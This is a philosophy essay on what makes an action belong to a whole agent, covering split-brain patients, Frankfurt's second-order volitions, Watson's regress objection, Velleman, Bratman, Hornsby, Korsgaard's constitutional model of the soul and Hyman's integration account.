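Integration also comes in degrees, whereas agents are counted in whole numbers. NR is more integrated than TJ, and N.G. more than J.W. BT's results may mean that integration jumps from low to full once enough fibres remain, as Bekir and colleagues suggest. If so, the number of agents may jump there too, but one patient can't establish this. Another view is that split-brain patients are unified in some ways and divided in others, and that there is no further fact about how many agents there are. Schechter thinks this may well be true, but she doubts that people can stick to it. As soon as we ask who drew the dollar sign, we start thinking of either one mind that has lost track of itself or two minds.

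Korsgaard offers a different solution, in which the number of agents depends on the activity. At home, where both hemispheres see the same kitchen and feel the same turn of the neck, the patient is one agent making breakfast. In the laboratory, while the dollar sign is on the screen and his eyes are on the mark, the coordination fails and he stops being one agent for a minute or so. Nagel considered the possibility that a patient has one mind at some times and two at others, and found it as unacceptable as all the alternatives. It seems strange that an experimenter could change how many agents are in the room by switching on a screen. The case is less strange if the patient was two cooperating agents all along, even at breakfast. We can find out by asking whether anything in him, at breakfast or in the laboratory, decides between what R intends and what L intends.

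## Which part of the mind could speak for the whole agent?

If anything in a split-brain patient decides between R's intentions and L's, it has to do more than let the stronger intention prevail. People with intact brains also have conflicting motives, and since the 1970s several philosophers have tried to explain what decides between such motives by giving one attitude a special position.

On the spokesperson view, an action is the agent's own when a particular privileged attitude produces or endorses it. Similarly, a press officer's statement counts as the ministry's, while a clerk's grumbling in the pub does not, although both work there. Three American philosophers have given the privileged position to different attitudes: Harry Frankfurt to desires about one's own desires, David Velleman to the desire to act in accordance with reasons, and Michael Bratman to long-term policies about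 what to count as a reason.

### Wanting to want

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argued that human beings seem to be the only animals that also have second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires.

Not all second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, matter for Frankfurt's purposes. He imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. The physician has no wish to take the drug, and may make sure he can't get any. By contrast, a man who wants to concentrate on his work may also want that desire to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone all the way to action that person's *will*. The man has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*,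 because he wants a certain desire to be his will. The physician doesn't have one, because he wants to feel the craving without being moved to act on it.

A will in this sense differs from an intention. Someone can firmly intend to leave a drug alone and then take it because the craving is stronger. Taking it was then his will, even though he had intended not to.

Frankfurt then describes two addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always give in. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. In forming this volition, he identifies with the desire to refrain, taking it as his own and regarding the craving as alien. When the craving wins, he is, in Frankfurt's phrase, "helplessly violated by his own desires".

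The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone with no second-order volitions. The wanton may also have conflicting desires and be very clever about finding money for the drug, but he doesn't care which desire moves him. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults are wantons about some of what they do.

Frankfurt's hierarchy explains how one side of an inner conflict can be the person's own side. Leontius presumably had a volition against looking at the corpses, so he ran towards them on a desire he didn't identify with. The hierarchy isn't meant to explain how anything can act at all, since Frankfurt calls wantons agents even though he denies that they are persons.

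### Watson's objection

In 1975 another American philosopher, Gary Watson, pointed out that a second-order volition is only another desire. It is unclear why its support should make any other desire the addict's own. He might, for example, have joined a group whose members all loathe their cravings, and picked up the loathing from them without ever deciding that they were right. He might then come to feel that the loathing is as foreign to him as the craving.

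If we say the volition is his own because he has a third-order desire in favour of it, the same question arises about that desire, and then about a fourth-order one. If every level needs backing from the next, none of his desires is ever his own, since no finite mind can complete the series. But if the series stops somewhere, we need a reason for stopping there instead of at the bottom, with the craving.

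Frankfurt had already recognized the threat of a regress in 1971. He answered that when someone identifies *decisively* with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that person has no further question to settle. Watson replied that this just means that "an interminable ascent to higher orders is not going to be permitted", and called it arbitrary.

Frankfurt later compared evaluating one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could in principle keep checking it forever, but if he is confident of the answer, it isn't arbitrary for him to stop. In the same way, Frankfurt thought, a person can stop evaluating his desires once he finds no conflict left among them. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt’s concept of identification*, objects that Frankfurt also lets people form their volitions capriciously, or for no reason at all.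 Chen imagines a man who has no doubts about a decision but, when asked why he made it, says that he just feels like it. His decision is still arbitrary.

This seems right about the comparison with arithmetic. Confidence in a sum is a good reason to stop checking because sums have correct answers, and Frankfurt doesn't think there is a correct answer about which desire to identify with. He could say instead that the commitment *makes* the desire the person's own, and that people's whims can be as much their own as anything else about them. That would be consistent, but he could no longer rely on the comparison to support his view.

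In the 1990s Frankfurt replaced the decision with what he called satisfaction, a state in which a person has no tendency to change how things stand in his mind. Because satisfaction is only the absence of such a tendency, it doesn't need a higher-order attitude to endorse it, which avoids a regress. Bratman worried that exhaustion or depression could produce the same absence. An addict too worn out to mind what he wants would then count as satisfied with it.

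Watson suggested that a person's values, rather than his higher-order desires, speak for him. Velleman answered that people can feel alienated from their values as well, and he looked for a motive from which such alienation is impossible.

### The end of a friendship

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend makes some offhand remarks, the man replies more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that, without his noticing, his grievances had hardened in the weeks before the meeting into a resolution to end the friendship over this difference, and that the resolution had made his replies sharp.

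The standard causal theory, which explains action by belief and desire, seems to fit this case. The man's resentments made him want to break with his friend, he could tell which words would do it, and the resulting resolution guided what he said. No electrode or hypnotist interfered. Yet he might fairly say, in Velleman's words, "It was my resentment speaking not I."

Velleman concludes that the ordinary story can be true of someone who takes no part in what his own attitudes bring about. So even when an agent does take part, the story can't explain what taking part consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories that rely on a similar contrast, between full-fledged action and "mere activity".

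Some philosophers respond by treating the agent as a cause separate from everything that happens in her mind. Velleman rejects this because he accepts a scientific picture in which only events and states cause anything. He models his alternative on the mind-body problem. Even if everything in the body is physical, there can still be a mind, as long as some of the body's workings do what minds do. Likewise, there can be an agent among the states of a mind if one of those states does what we credit the agent with doing.

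He sets two conditions on such a state. First, it must do the agent's job, which is to consider the motives that might move her, see which provides the better reason for acting, and add her force to that motive so that it can win even if it started out weaker. Second, it must be a motive that she never reviews in her practical thinking, at any level. If she could review it, she could reject it, and Watson's question about whether it was really hers would return. The agent is also the one who reviews her motives, so whatever plays her role must drive the review and can't be examined in it.

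Velleman's candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the thirsty man's thirst has a strength of 5 and his wish to stay well has a strength of 3. Those two desires alone would lead him to drink. But he sees that the foul water gives him better reason to refuse, so his desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its own strength, say 4, to his wish to stay well, and he refuses by 7 to 5. The stronger side still wins, but the strength of each side now depends partly on how good the reasons for it seem to him. This largely answers Bobonich's worry about the strongest desire.

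In the friendship case, the man's resentments produced his resolution directly. His desire to act in accordance with reasons had no effect, and he never considered whether he had reason to lose his friend.

Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, gives a simpler example of the same gap. A man terrified of fire hears an alarm and runs for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and he leaves because of it, but in his panic he doesn't recognise that it counts in favour of leaving. Silverstein would attribute the behaviour to the man's fear and not simply to the man.

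Silverstein discusses a harder case from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. A man runs out of his burning house, leaving his family inside. When challenged, he admits that the danger doesn't justify what he is doing at all, but says it is still his reason for doing it. It would be strange to tell him that he isn't really running away. Velleman can probably account for this case, because by "reasons" he means considerations that make an action intelligible to the person who performs it, and this man understands why he is running.

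### Policies

Bratman's candidate, the self-governing policy, has more content. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, describes the view in detail before attacking it. A plan is an intention that normally stays in place until something gives you special cause to reconsider it. A policy is an open-ended plan for dealing with situations of a certain kind, and Bratman calls a policy self-governing when it concerns a person's own deliberation. A hiring committee might agree to give an applicant's research area a lot of weight and to ignore rank. Similarly, someone with a temper might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish to get even.

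Several conditions keep out impostors:

- The policy has to shape how she actually deliberates.
- She can't hold it only because having it is useful, as when somebody pays her to have it.
- It can't conceal its own function. Someone who never starts writing before he has sharpened his pencils and reorganised his files has a policy of procrastination, whatever he thinks it is.
- It has to support its own continued operation.
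- It mustn't conflict with her other self-governing policies. This is Bratman's version of satisfaction.

Bratman holds that to identify with a desire is to have a policy of this kind in favour of letting the desire set ends in one's deliberation. He accepts, as Parfit did, that a person persists through psychological connections, and policies are especially good at producing them. Someone may act today on a decision she made last week, and she made that decision because of a policy she has had for years. Since these policies help to make her the same person over time, and also settle which of her desires she treats as reasons, Bratman takes them to have authority, so that what they endorse counts as what she endorses.

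Bratman requires only a motive that the person doesn't in fact disown, whereas Velleman wanted one that nobody *can* disown. Millgram thinks this makes Bratman's view the saner of the two, and says that Velleman's choice of motive strikes everybody who meets it as "wacko".

### Three accounts of the addict

Frankfurt, Velleman and Bratman can all say that when the unwilling addict takes the drug, the action isn't fully his own. For Frankfurt, the addict wants a different desire to move him. For Velleman, the addict added his own motivation to the side of abstaining, but it wasn't enough. For Bratman, the addict has policies against treating the craving as a reason.

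Bratman requires a policy to be effective, and an addict who gives in every time doesn't seem to have an effective policy of abstaining. If he has none, nothing in him has the authority to disown the craving. The best answer is probably that his policy does govern his deliberation, in which he never counts the craving as a reason to take the drug, and that the craving moves him without passing through deliberation.

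The three accounts seem to disagree about two other addicts. The first has for years had a policy against taking the drug, and still thinks he has better reason to abstain, but tonight, on a whim, he wholeheartedly wants his craving to win. The second has the same policy, with no exceptions, but has broken his leg far from any hospital. The drug is the only painkiller in the house, and he sees that he has good reason to take it. Neither case appears in any of the three accounts, so the verdicts below are what the accounts seem to imply.

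| Is taking the drug fully his own action? | Frankfurt | Velleman | Bratman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He hates the craving and always gives in | No | No | No |
| He welcomes the craving tonight, on a whim | Yes | No | No |
| He takes it for the pain, against his policy | Yes, if he wants the wish for relief to move him | Yes | No, unless another of his policies allows for it |

Frankfurt and Velleman also disagree about the wanton. Frankfurt thinks that a wanton has no side in the conflicts between his own desires. But a wanton who reasons about how to get the drug may well be responding to what he sees as reasons, which is what Velleman thinks an agent contributes. Velleman could therefore count much of the wanton's scheming as full-fledged action.

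Bratman's verdict on the man with the broken leg looks wrong. The man seems more in charge of himself when he overrides the policy than he would be if he stuck to it and lay there in agony. Frankfurt's verdict on the whim is easier to defend, since people sometimes throw themselves into things they think are a bad idea, and they don't usually disown those actions afterwards.

### Why should this attitude have authority?

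Watson's objection applies to any privileged attitude, not just to desires about desires, and this general version is the authority problem. If a person could be alienated from a privileged attitude, then either it needs her endorsement, which starts a regress, or it has authority without her endorsement, and then it is hard to see why her other attitudes should need it.

Bratman claims that certain policies hold a person together over time, and concludes that they speak for her. Millgram can find no real argument for that step. A book's cover holds the book together, and a police force may hold a state together, but neither speaks for what it holds together. Millgram also gives a counterexample from his own daydreams. He could spend every summer elaborating policies for giving away a fortune that he will never have. These policies would persist, and he would have no inclination to change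 them, but they would not speak for him because they would still be only a fantasy.

The counterexample is not very strong. Policies for an imaginary fortune never guide actual deliberation, so Bratman can say that they do very little to organise a life. The missing argument is a bigger problem. A woman may have spent thirty years treating her father's approval as a weighty reason, and that policy may have organised her career, marriage and choice of house. If she now feels that the policy was never really hers, telling her how much it has organised is not much of an answer.

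Velleman's answer, the desire to act for reasons, is better, at least at first. Suppose someone can't buy a jar of jam without comparing all the labels, and she wants to be rid of her need for reasons because it wastes her time. But that is a reason, so the desire she is complaining about also motivates her complaint. She can stop being moved by it for a while by getting drunk or panicking, but then she also stops being an agent in Velleman's full sense.

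"The desire to act in accordance with reasons" could mean a desire to act for *some* reason or a desire to act for the *best* reasons. Anything that acts in the full sense plausibly can't avoid having the first desire, but that desire can't settle the conflict between taking the drug and abstaining, because the addict can see a reason for each. The second desire could settle it, but people seem able to lose that desire and go on acting, as Setiya's man does when he leaves his family in the fire.

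Velleman could answer that this is a single desire, because actions can be more or less intelligible, and wanting to make sense of what one does includes wanting to make more sense of it. Velleman (2014) argues that action has a constitutive aim, something that makes for success in action as such. Elsewhere he identifies this aim as self-understanding, which governs action much as truth governs belief. This reconciles the two readings but raises another problem. After ten years of giving in every evening, an addict may find it much easier to understand giving in again than suddenly refusing. Velleman would have to show that refusing makes more sense in light of everything else the addict cares about, and for some addicts it may not.

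Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, suggests that part of the trouble comes from treating two questions as one. When we ask whether an attitude belongs to someone, we may be asking whether we can credit or criticise him for it, or whether it makes him who he is. Scanlon describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously. When he makes plans with other people, he has to remind himself to think about her. His wife may appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish that he didn't need to make it.

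The husband presumably has all the privileged attitudes. He wants his concern for his wife to move him, he sees that he has reason to consider her, and he has a policy of doing so. Yet his inattentive first reactions are also his, and Scanlon thinks it would be odd to deny this, given how much such reactions matter between people who love each other. This counts against using the spokesperson view to decide which *attitudes* a person has, though it doesn't refute the view as an account of *actions*, since the husband acts well. The unwilling addict may not endorse his craving, but if it regularly makes the drug seem worth taking, that is still a fact about what he is like.

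### Can someone disown the privileged attitude?

The man with the broken leg has to break one policy, but Millgram asks what happens when someone has to abandon nearly all of them. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s whose policies include taking his old supervisor's advice, not basing major decisions on outlandish rumours, and keeping politics out of his career. The professor loses his post and has to wear a star. His supervisor tells him that things will get better, and the rumours about what happens to people who are arrested are extremely outlandish. His policies all favour staying, but he ought to abandon them and flee.

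Bratman thinks that a person can use some policies to revise others, and may gradually replace them all. But some policy always has to support the change, and the professor has none that does. Philosophers who hear the example tend to propose a policy that would have saved him, such as stopping to think in an emergency. Millgram answers that nobody can work out in advance how to handle what they can't anticipate, and that a policy broad enough to cover everything would be thoughtless to adopt. Even if the professor had a policy for emergencies, he may not recognise his situation as the sort he had in mind.

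If he does flee, Bratman's account can't explain how the decision is his. Bratman claims to describe only one way of governing oneself, so he can allow that there are others. But the omission is awkward, because a man who abandons his lifelong assumptions and gets on a train seems to be a very clear case of someone thinking for himself. Millgram thinks accounts based on higher-order desires have the same problem.

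The professor's case doesn't obviously affect Velleman's view. The professor sees that he has overwhelming reason to leave, and his desire to act in accordance with reasons moves him to go, whatever his policies were. The desire can do this because it has so little content of its own. A policy of ignoring rumours has enough content to settle a hard choice, so it can also turn out to be mistaken, and its owner can reject it. The bare desire to act for reasons is much harder to reject, but it settles much less. For example, it doesn't settle the choice of the addict who sees a reason on each side. This looks like a general difficulty in finding an attitude that can speak for the agent, because an attitude that settles more also contains more that someone could reject.

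### Is it a mistake to look for the agent in the mind?

The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby thinks the search was misguided. In *Agency and Alienation* she argues that Velleman's problem arises only because he begins with a picture of states and events causing one another, in which no person appears. Adding another state to that picture can't bring the person back, because whole human beings act, not something inside their minds. The addition also comes too late, because the person was already involved in the causes of the action, as the man was when his own resentment ended the friendship.

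Hornsby imagines a woman called Jane who receives a full account of the nerve impulses and chemistry involved in raising an arm, but one that doesn't mention any organism in which they occur. Jane can work out how a limb comes to rise, but she can't find anyone raising it, and more details of the same kind won't help.

Hornsby's own account starts with people and what they can do. Someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, if in trying she exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and if her arm goes up because she tries. This excludes cases in which a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement. Hornsby readily admits that the account is circular, since it explains raising one's arm intentionally in terms of raising it at will. She thinks we shouldn't expect an analysis that gets rid of the agent.

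Hornsby treats alienation as a matter of degree. An ideal agent would have complete self-control and self-knowledge and would always act wholeheartedly, and real people fall short of this ideal. The unwilling addict lacks self-control, but the craving is his and he takes the drug. Hornsby contrasts him with people who have anarchic hand syndrome, a rare effect of brain injury in which a hand moves against the patient's will. No desire or emotion of the patient's explains those movements, so it makes more sense to attribute them to stray forces in the brain.

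She also points out how much ordinary behaviour the theories neglect. A woman puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper on the way to her bus. She isn't deliberating or expressing deep values, but nothing is wrong with her agency, so she doesn't fit easily into Velleman's division between defective and full-blooded action. Velleman could reply that her desire to act in accordance with reasons is working in the background, since she would stop if she noticed that the coat was someone else's. This is plausible, but it makes the desire look less like something that speaks for the whole agent and more like one of her many capacities.

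Hornsby's main argument is less convincing than her examples. A list of every car on a motorway, with its position and speed, may describe a traffic jam without mentioning one. Similarly, states and events may add up to a person acting even if a description of them doesn't mention a person. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, compares the dispute to an older one about mind and brain, in which some philosophers argue that if brain events are enough to cause a movement, thoughts have nothing left to cause. One reply is that the two don't compete, and Himmelreich observes that the equivalent reply has received much less attention in the debate about agents. If the man's attitudes can cause his words while he also causes them, Velleman doesn't need one special state to stand in for him.

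Hornsby may then be right that no single state has to play the agent's role, even if she is wrong that an agent can't consist of states and events. But her account assumes that each human being is one agent with one set of capacities. This assumption is harmless for the man who lost his friend, but it is in doubt for Sperry's split-brain patient. Hornsby can correctly attribute both the patient's drawing and his mistaken report of it to the same human being without establishing whether they came from one set of intentions or two.

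## Does unity come from a ruling part or from how the parts are organised?

On Velleman's account, the thirsty man refuses the water because his desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its strength to the weaker side, which then wins. This refines an old picture in which motives are forces and the strongest one moves the person. Traditionally, the two main forces are reason and passion, and a good person is someone in whom reason usually prevails. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), Korsgaard calls this the combat model and argues for replacing it with a model in which the parts do different jobs.

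### The trouble with winning

Korsgaard starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who complained that everybody talks of a combat between reason and passion and urges us to side with reason. Hume objected that reason isn't a force, so it can't fight passion. Korsgaard thinks the combat model would be flawed even if reason were a force, because it leaves out the person.

If an action is just the outcome of a struggle between forces inside someone, it is hard to say how it differs from a blush or a twitch. A blush also results from what goes on inside a person, but nobody thinks she does it. This model also treats good and bad conduct alike, because the person is overcome in both cases. When she gives in to temptation, we say that passion overcame her. But if reason is another force of the same kind, then reason overcomes her when she resists.

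If we add a person who chooses whether to follow reason or passion, she is neither of them, and it is unclear what she would choose with. The philosophers Hume had in mind supposed that she weighs the merits of reason and passion, finding reason reliable and passion blind. But weighing merits is already reasoning, so she must have sided with reason before choosing, and we can't explain how she ever chooses passion.

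A defender of the combat model could reply that the person is the whole collection of forces, so whatever they jointly produce is her doing. This avoids the need for an extra chooser, but it seems to imply that blushing is also something she does.

### Proposing, deciding and carrying out

Korsgaard finds her alternative, the constitutional model, in the *Republic*. She points out that Plato doesn't need conflict to distinguish reason from appetite. When a thirsty man simply drinks, Plato describes his soul as assenting to the drink, as if somebody had asked it a question. So there are two jobs here even when nothing goes wrong, and a third if we add that people sometimes decide on something and then let fear or pleasure divert them. Korsgaard matches the jobs to Plato's three parts:

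1. Appetite makes a proposal. The man's thirst makes the water seem worth drinking.
2. Reason decides whether to act on the proposal.
3. Spirit carries out the decision.

Plato's ideal city works the same way. The farmers, craftsmen and merchants say what they need, the rulers answer yes or no, and a class of soldiers and police carries out the decision.

Korsgaard draws a test for attributing actions from the comparison with a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta hasn't gone to war with Athens unless the man is a soldier acting under his rulers' direction. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, gives a modern version. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, however loudly he speaks. But if the foreign minister makes the same demand, even quietly, Canada has made it, because its constitution gives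 the minister that job.

Similarly, an action belongs to the whole person when it comes about in the way her parts are organised to make decisions. The thirsty man's refusal is his because his thirst proposed drinking and his reason rejected the proposal. If he had considered the matter and decided to drink, drinking would have been just as much his own action. The combat model has no good way to explain this.

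Parfit compared a person to a nation, which exists but is nothing more than its citizens living together on a territory. In her earlier article on personal identity, Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state. She uses "nation" to mean a group with a shared history and traditions. A nation can become a state by adopting a way to resolve conflicts, make decisions and plan. Without one, a people can share a language for centuries and still have nobody who could sign a treaty on its behalf. Becoming a state does not create an entity separate from the citizens, who have only agreed to treat certain decisions as everyone's.

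Like a nation, a body full of connected memories, habits and desires becomes an agent when those parts have a settled procedure for deciding, which they need because they share one body.

### Where the procedure gets its authority

On spokesperson views, an attitude speaks for the agent because of its own features. Korsgaard also gives reason a special position, but reason has that position because of how the whole agent is organised. On her view, the thirsty man identifies with his constitution, which gives reason the authority to decide. She denies both that he *is* his reason and that his thirst is an intruder.

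This moves the authority problem to the constitution, where Korsgaard has an answer. When a jury acquits a defendant, the acquittal stands even if evidence of his guilt turns up later. An elected candidate takes office even if she is hopeless at the job. The good results of these procedures can't explain this, since we would then ignore a procedure whenever we knew its result was bad. Korsgaard argues that a group can't act as a group without some procedure whose results everybody accepts. A person likewise needs some way of deciding in order to act as one person.

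One might still ask what gives reason the authority to decide among a person's motives. Korsgaard discusses the political equivalent in her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, in a passage that a forum user, NonZeroSum, posted as *Kant and the Constitutional Model (Christine Korsgaard)*. In her example, ninety-eight of a hundred people want majority rule and the other two want a man called Solomon to decide everything. The ninety-eight can't settle the matter by outvoting the two, because the dispute is about whether majorities should rule. Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks this stops mattering once the people govern through separate offices under a law that binds everyone, because then no faction rules over the rest. She calls the unity that comes from one part ruling another "just a poor earthly substitute".

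So a person's constitution may not need a proper founding, as long as one part doesn't dominate the others. But many dictatorships have gone to war and signed treaties, just as other states have.

### Plato's badly ruled souls

Plato thinks injustice in a soul is a kind of civil war, and a city in civil war doesn't act, though its factions do. It seems to follow that an unjust person never does anything. Socrates says nearly this in the first book of the *Republic*, where he argues that a gang of robbers who cheated each other couldn't carry out a robbery, and that completely unjust people can't achieve anything either. Korsgaard admits that this looks wrong, since we see many unjust people getting things done.

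She answers that a soul's constitution can work without being just, as a legislature can follow every rule and still pass an unjust law. In Books VIII and IX, Plato describes four such souls, each worse than the last and named after a type of city.

The *timocratic* person lives by honour. He fights bravely for his city, but he may be unable to surrender even when that is best for the city, because surrender looks disgraceful to him. The *oligarchic* person lives by prudence. He satisfies the desires that keep him alive and solvent and holds the others down because they are expensive, not because it would be wrong to indulge them. Plato says this person is in a way two people, and a big enough temptation can make him lose control.

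The *democratic* person gives every desire its turn, as if drawing lots. Korsgaard illustrates this with Jeremy, a student who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels restless, so he goes for a walk. He goes into a shop for a book he saw in the window, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he leaves before the beer comes, and by then he is in too much pain to study. Each impulse stops him from carrying out the one before, and although they might have fitted together on another evening, that would have been luck.

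Korsgaard says that the unity of these three souls depends on circumstances. The timocrat stays unified until honour conflicts with the good of the city, and the oligarch until somebody tempts him enough. The truly just person would stay unified whatever happened, even under torture.

This explanation doesn't fit Plato's fourth soul, the *tyrannical* one, in which a single obsessive desire makes everything else serve it. For example, a collector who wants one particular painting might sell his house, lie to his brother about their inheritance, and spend two years befriending the painting's owner, without ever having an evening like Jeremy's. His parts are extremely well organised, and nothing seems likely to divert him.

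Korsgaard recognises in a footnote that the tyrant's problem isn't instability. She compares him to someone with a delusion, who can arrange everything else in his life around it but loses his grip on the world. She says this is only a sketch and that her argument needs a fuller account. The comparison seems to fit some obsessives better than others. The collector, for example, may be perfectly accurate about what he is doing to his brother, the price of the painting and the owner's weaknesses.

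Her rejection of the combat model offers a better reply. If a desire's winning once doesn't make the action the person's own, it isn't obvious why its winning every time should. The collector's affection for his brother can still lead to proposals about what to do, but no part of him considers them on their merits. Even so, he deliberates, keeps to his plans and would defend what he is doing, and it would be strange to tell the brother that the collector hadn't really cheated him.

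### Do evil people fully act?

The general objection is that Korsgaard has to deny that evil people fully act. She notices the same problem in Kant, who sometimes seems to hold that only action that follows the moral law is free, and that desires simply cause all other actions. If so, it would be hard to blame anyone for acting badly. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* argues that she never solves the problem, and that anyone who wants self-constitution to be the key to agency must give up the parts of her theory that come from Plato and Kant.

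Korsgaard replies that an action can be better or worse as an action, just as a house can be better or worse as a house. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so even a greedy and incompetent builder has to try to make something that keeps the rain out. If the roof leaks, he has still built a house, though a bad one. We stop calling it a house only when it falls far enough short. On her view, acting is making yourself into one agent, and a bad action does this badly.

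Korsgaard gives the example of Harriet, based on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is an adult citizen of a modern democracy and nobody forces her to do anything, but whenever she has an important decision to make, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Her actions are her own, since she chooses to follow Emma, but she governs herself poorly. Korsgaard thinks that a bad person follows his desires in much the same way, without thinking enough about whether to act on them.

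Garnett doubts that the parts of Korsgaard's theory that make action possible come in degrees. Korsgaard argues that you either act on some general principle or are a heap of impulses, with nothing in between. Likewise, a group either has a constitution or doesn't. How *well* a constitution unifies those who live under it does come in degrees, but Korsgaard needs a separate argument that acting requires this second kind of unity. A thing can be a good example of its type without having every kind of unity. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts clash, which doesn't make it a worse shelter, and republican constitutions divide power on purpose.

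He also asks what is wrong with Jeremy, who never breaks his principle of doing whatever he most wants at the moment. A perfectly just student could have the same evening. If the book were a rare edition his father would love, and he hoped to win Neil's affection, each change of plan might be sensible, but he would still end up with no book, no beer and a headache. Korsgaard could fairly say that this student had some basis for weighing one project against another, while Jeremy had only his latest impulse. But then the two students differ in judgement, and the collector's behaviour still looks more unified than either student's.

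Another defence of Korsgaard is that the wicked really are worse at acting. Timothy Chappell considers it in *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (2010), his review of her book. He observes that the frighteningly effective villains people think of tend to be fictional, like Shakespeare's Richard III or Vito Corleone in *The Godfather*. Hitler, he says, got up at ten, ranted at his generals all morning and slept through the afternoon, while Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms and medals. Chappell thinks the great crimes of history mostly happen when efficient and honest people do what the wicked and ineffectual tell them to.

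He concedes in a footnote that Hitler may have been more effectual in the 1930s. The bigger problem is that the objection isn't about effectiveness. A man who gets up at ten and then orders a massacre has still fully ordered it, and it remains his order if others carry it out efficiently.

Korsgaard can avoid most of this by separating the question of whether an action is somebody's own from the question of whether their way of deciding is good, though she wanted to keep the two together. An action is somebody's own if it results from some settled way of deciding, however bad. The collector and Harriet both meet this condition, and so do the people Chappell describes. Chappell also raises the case of the painter Gauguin, who on the usual telling left his family to paint in Tahiti. He may have become more unified by going, and still have done wrong. Korsgaard then loses her argument that anyone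 who acts at all is already committed to acting morally. But she keeps her account of whose action it is, and evil people count as fully acting.

A case that Garnett takes from Frankfurt is harder for the constitutional model. A mother thinks about whether to give up her child for adoption and concludes that she should. When it is time to sign the papers, she can't bring herself to do it and keeps the child, though she hasn't reconsidered the reasons. On this model, reason had made its decision and some other motive overturned it, which in a state would be a coup. Yet Frankfurt thinks that few choices could be more her own.

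### Hyman's spider

Hyman looks for cognitive and motor systems working together. His account would easily accommodate the mother's case because it doesn't require identifying which part of her decided. He illustrates the idea with a spider.

A spider has special parts for some of its activities, such as silk glands for spinning webs and poison glands for killing prey, but we say that the spider killed the fly, not that its poison gland did. To kill a moving fly, the spider has to use its senses to guide its movements from moment to moment. Hyman therefore suggests attributing movements to the whole spider when they result from its sensory and motor systems working together.

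For human beings he replaces the sensory system with the cognitive one, because thought and emotion also guide what we do. So walking to the shop counts as something you do, but your heartbeat counts only as something your heart does.

Behind this is a general claim that the agency of any complex thing is really collective. Hyman calls a human being an integrated colony of cells with different functions, and compares it to a university. A university can award degrees, though no lecturer, office or exam board can do so alone, and neither can the rector. It awards them through the combined work of its parts. (Hyman uses "agent" for anything that can cause change, so for him even cyanide is one. But here he is explaining what makes an action attributable to a whole human being.)

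The university example arguably supports Korsgaard as much as Hyman. The university's parts can award a degree together only because its statutes define what each part may do. A certificate printed by the same people as a joke would not confer a degree. The spider is a better example for Hyman because its parts cooperate without statutes. It suggests that cooperation between parts can be enough for something to act as a whole, at least where nobody expects it to have considered its reasons.

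Hyman's account also treats the actions of good and evil people alike. When the collector lies to his brother, his cognitive and motor systems work together, so the lie is his action. But the account doesn't explain why a person who has thought something over seems to stand behind what she does in a way that a spider doesn't, which is what Korsgaard was trying to explain.

### Sums and snakes

*On Action and Integration* raises the objection that sums done in the head needn't come from the motor system. Hyman could reply that the motor system has a larger role in thinking than we suppose. There is a lot of evidence for this. People who imagine speaking slightly tense the muscles they speak with. Seeing a hammer, or reading the word "leg", activates motor areas of the brain. In people with Parkinson's disease, imagined movements slow down much as real ones do.

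The paper gives three reasons why this doesn't rescue Hyman. First, the motor activity may be a by-product of the thinking rather than part of what produces it. Second, some patients who can't plan movements or use tools because of brain damage still have no trouble with concepts, and a completely paralysed person could presumably still do sums. Third, most of the evidence concerns thoughts about bodily movement or things we handle, whereas nothing in particular happens in the muscles when someone thinks about patience or justice.

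If Hyman no longer required the motor system's involvement in mental actions and asked only that the cognitive system's operations be integrated, he would count too much as mental action. For example, the brain does a great deal of integrated cognitive work to combine the colour, shape and movement of a ball into a single perceived object, but this isn't something you do.

Hyman's original version may have the same fault. If you come across a snake, you feel afraid and your body gets ready to run or fight. These changes involve both the cognitive and the motor systems, so on his account you would be making yourself afraid, whereas most people would say the snake frightened you. This seems the more serious of the two problems, since it affects ordinary bodily reactions as well as sums.

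### What the executive system does

The paper's solution is to require integration by the executive system, the set of processes that carry out executive functions. Psychologists usually sort these functions into three groups:

- *Working memory* brings information to mind and keeps it available during a task.
- *Inhibition* suppresses distractions, unwanted thoughts and automatic responses that would get in the way.
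- *Cognitive flexibility* activates the abilities that a task needs and switches between tasks.

The philosopher Denis Buehler gives the example of looking for a robin. You have to keep in mind roughly what a robin looks like, move your eyes around the garden, recall where robins tend to sit, and ignore the lawnmower next door. Vision, memory and the eye muscles each do part of this, and the executive system keeps them working towards the same goal.

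On the revised account, an action belongs to the whole human being when it results from the executive system integrating the work of the other systems. Doing a sum in your head counts, because you have to hold the intermediate figures in mind and ignore distractions. Combining a ball's colour and shape doesn't count. The first jolt of fear at a snake presumably doesn't either, though carefully backing away from it would.

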